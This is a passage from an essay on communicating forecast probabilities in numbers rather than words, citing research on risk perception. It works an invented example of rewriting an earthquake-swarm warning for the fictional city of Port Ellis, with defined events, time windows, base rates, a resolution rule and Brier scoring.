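For small probabilities, the best evidence comes from medicine. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a review, describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" put its chance at 18 percent on average, while those who read the numerical equivalent put it at 2.1 percent. Giving the number removed most of the error, but if the study used the official definition of "rare", at most 0.1 percent, the average estimate was still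 too high by a factor of at least 20.

People are also more likely to pass on uncertainty accurately when it is stated in numbers rather than words. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) found this by having people retell messages from official documents. This matters for warnings, which most people hear from a journalist or a neighbour.

Collins and Mandel found that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than numbers do, which agrees with the migraine experiment. This strength is a defect for an intelligence agency that is supposed to stay out of policy. A civil defence office does want to give advice, but it can do so openly in a separate sentence.

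Numbers don't guarantee sensible decisions either. In an experiment on evacuating an imaginary town before an eruption, Doyle, McClure and colleagues found that fewer people chose to evacuate when the forecast was in words than when it was in equivalent numbers. It isn't obvious which rate was right, but many participants misunderstood how the probability related to the time window, and more of them evacuated in the less likely of two scenarios. A forecast needs to state the time window next to the number, and probably include a second window for comparison.

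### Rewriting "a damaging earthquake is likely soon"

Suppose a swarm of small earthquakes has begun near the invented city of Port Ellis, and local seismologists have drafted the sentence "A damaging earthquake is likely soon." All the figures below are also invented.

A forecast first needs to define the event it predicts. Whether an earthquake is "damaging" depends on the buildings as much as on the earthquake, and people can argue afterwards about how many cracked walls amount to damage. "An earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 50 kilometres of Port Ellis city hall" is easier to check. A forecast can't be scored unless its event can be checked, but the choice of magnitude 6 and 50 kilometres is a judgement. This definition would exclude a shallow magnitude 5.7 earthquake directly under the city, which could do more harm than a magnitude 6 earthquake 50 kilometres away.

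Next, the seismologists replace "soon" with three windows, all starting at noon on 1 March 2027 and lasting a week, a year and ten years. A single date would mislead people. Forethought notes that most readers treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. The Cook Strait study somewhat supports adding a near window to a longer one. The choice of windows is a judgement based on what residents have to decide: whether to sleep elsewhere this week, bolt the bookshelves this year and strengthen the house this decade.

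Forecasters can replace "likely" with probabilities and give the base rate alongside them. During an earthquake swarm, for example, they could say that an earthquake of the kind being forecast usually has a 1 percent chance a year, and that the swarm has raised the danger for now.

| Window | Forecast (invented) | Usual chance (invented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 40 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 20 |
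| 1 year | 200 in 10,000 | 100 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 10 years | 1,000 in 10,000 | 950 in 10,000 | 1.1 |

"Likely" is wrong for every window, since even the ten-year chance is only 10 percent. The seismologists probably meant "much likelier than usual", which is true for the coming week but hardly true for the decade. Readers would need both columns, because they might leave the city if told only that the risk was twenty times the usual, or dismiss the risk if told only that it was 0.4 percent.

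The experiments on words and numbers support giving the figures. They don't show that the forecast must also include the usual chance. Including it is a judgement, but without it readers have little way of knowing whether 40 in 10,000 is high. Always using 10,000 as the denominator is also a judgement. It saves readers from comparing "1 in 250" with "1 in 5,000", where the larger number means the smaller risk. The figures would come partly from records of past swarms and partly from the seismologists' opinion of how closely this one resembles them, and the forecasters should say so.

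A resolution rule specifies how to judge whether the forecast event happened. Early estimates of magnitude can change, so the seismologists use the magnitude and location listed in the national earthquake catalogue 30 days after the event. Thirty days is arbitrary, but setting it in advance prevents a dispute over whether an earthquake first measured at 5.9 and later revised to 6.0 counts.

The last addition is a review date. The weekly figure will be out of date within days if the swarm dies down or grows, so the forecast expires on 8 March, when the seismologists will issue another. They will update it sooner if an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more strikes. The principle follows from the way the hazard changes during a swarm, while the exact triggers are a judgement. The finished forecast is longer than the original sentence, but a local newspaper could still print it whole:

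> We estimate a 40 in 10,000 chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more within 50 km of Port Ellis city hall between noon on 1 March and noon on 8 March 2027. In a normal week the chance is 2 in 10,000. The chance is 200 in 10,000 over the year to 1 March 2028, twice the usual figure, and about 1,000 in 10,000 over ten years, close to normal. These estimates combine records of past swarms with our own judgement. We will use the national catalogue, as it stands 30 days after any earthquake, to decide whether the earthquake counts. We will replace this forecast on 8 March, or earlier if an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more occurs. We recommend securing heavy furniture today and storing water.

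If the week passes quietly, the weekly forecast of 40 in 10,000 will have a Brier score of 0.000016. That is almost perfect, but it is almost meaningless as a measure of the forecast's quality, because a forecast of 2 in 10,000 would have scored even better. The seismologists should still record the forecast, along with those for every other swarm in the country, because they need the whole collection to check whether the forecast event follows about 40 in every 10,000 such forecasts.
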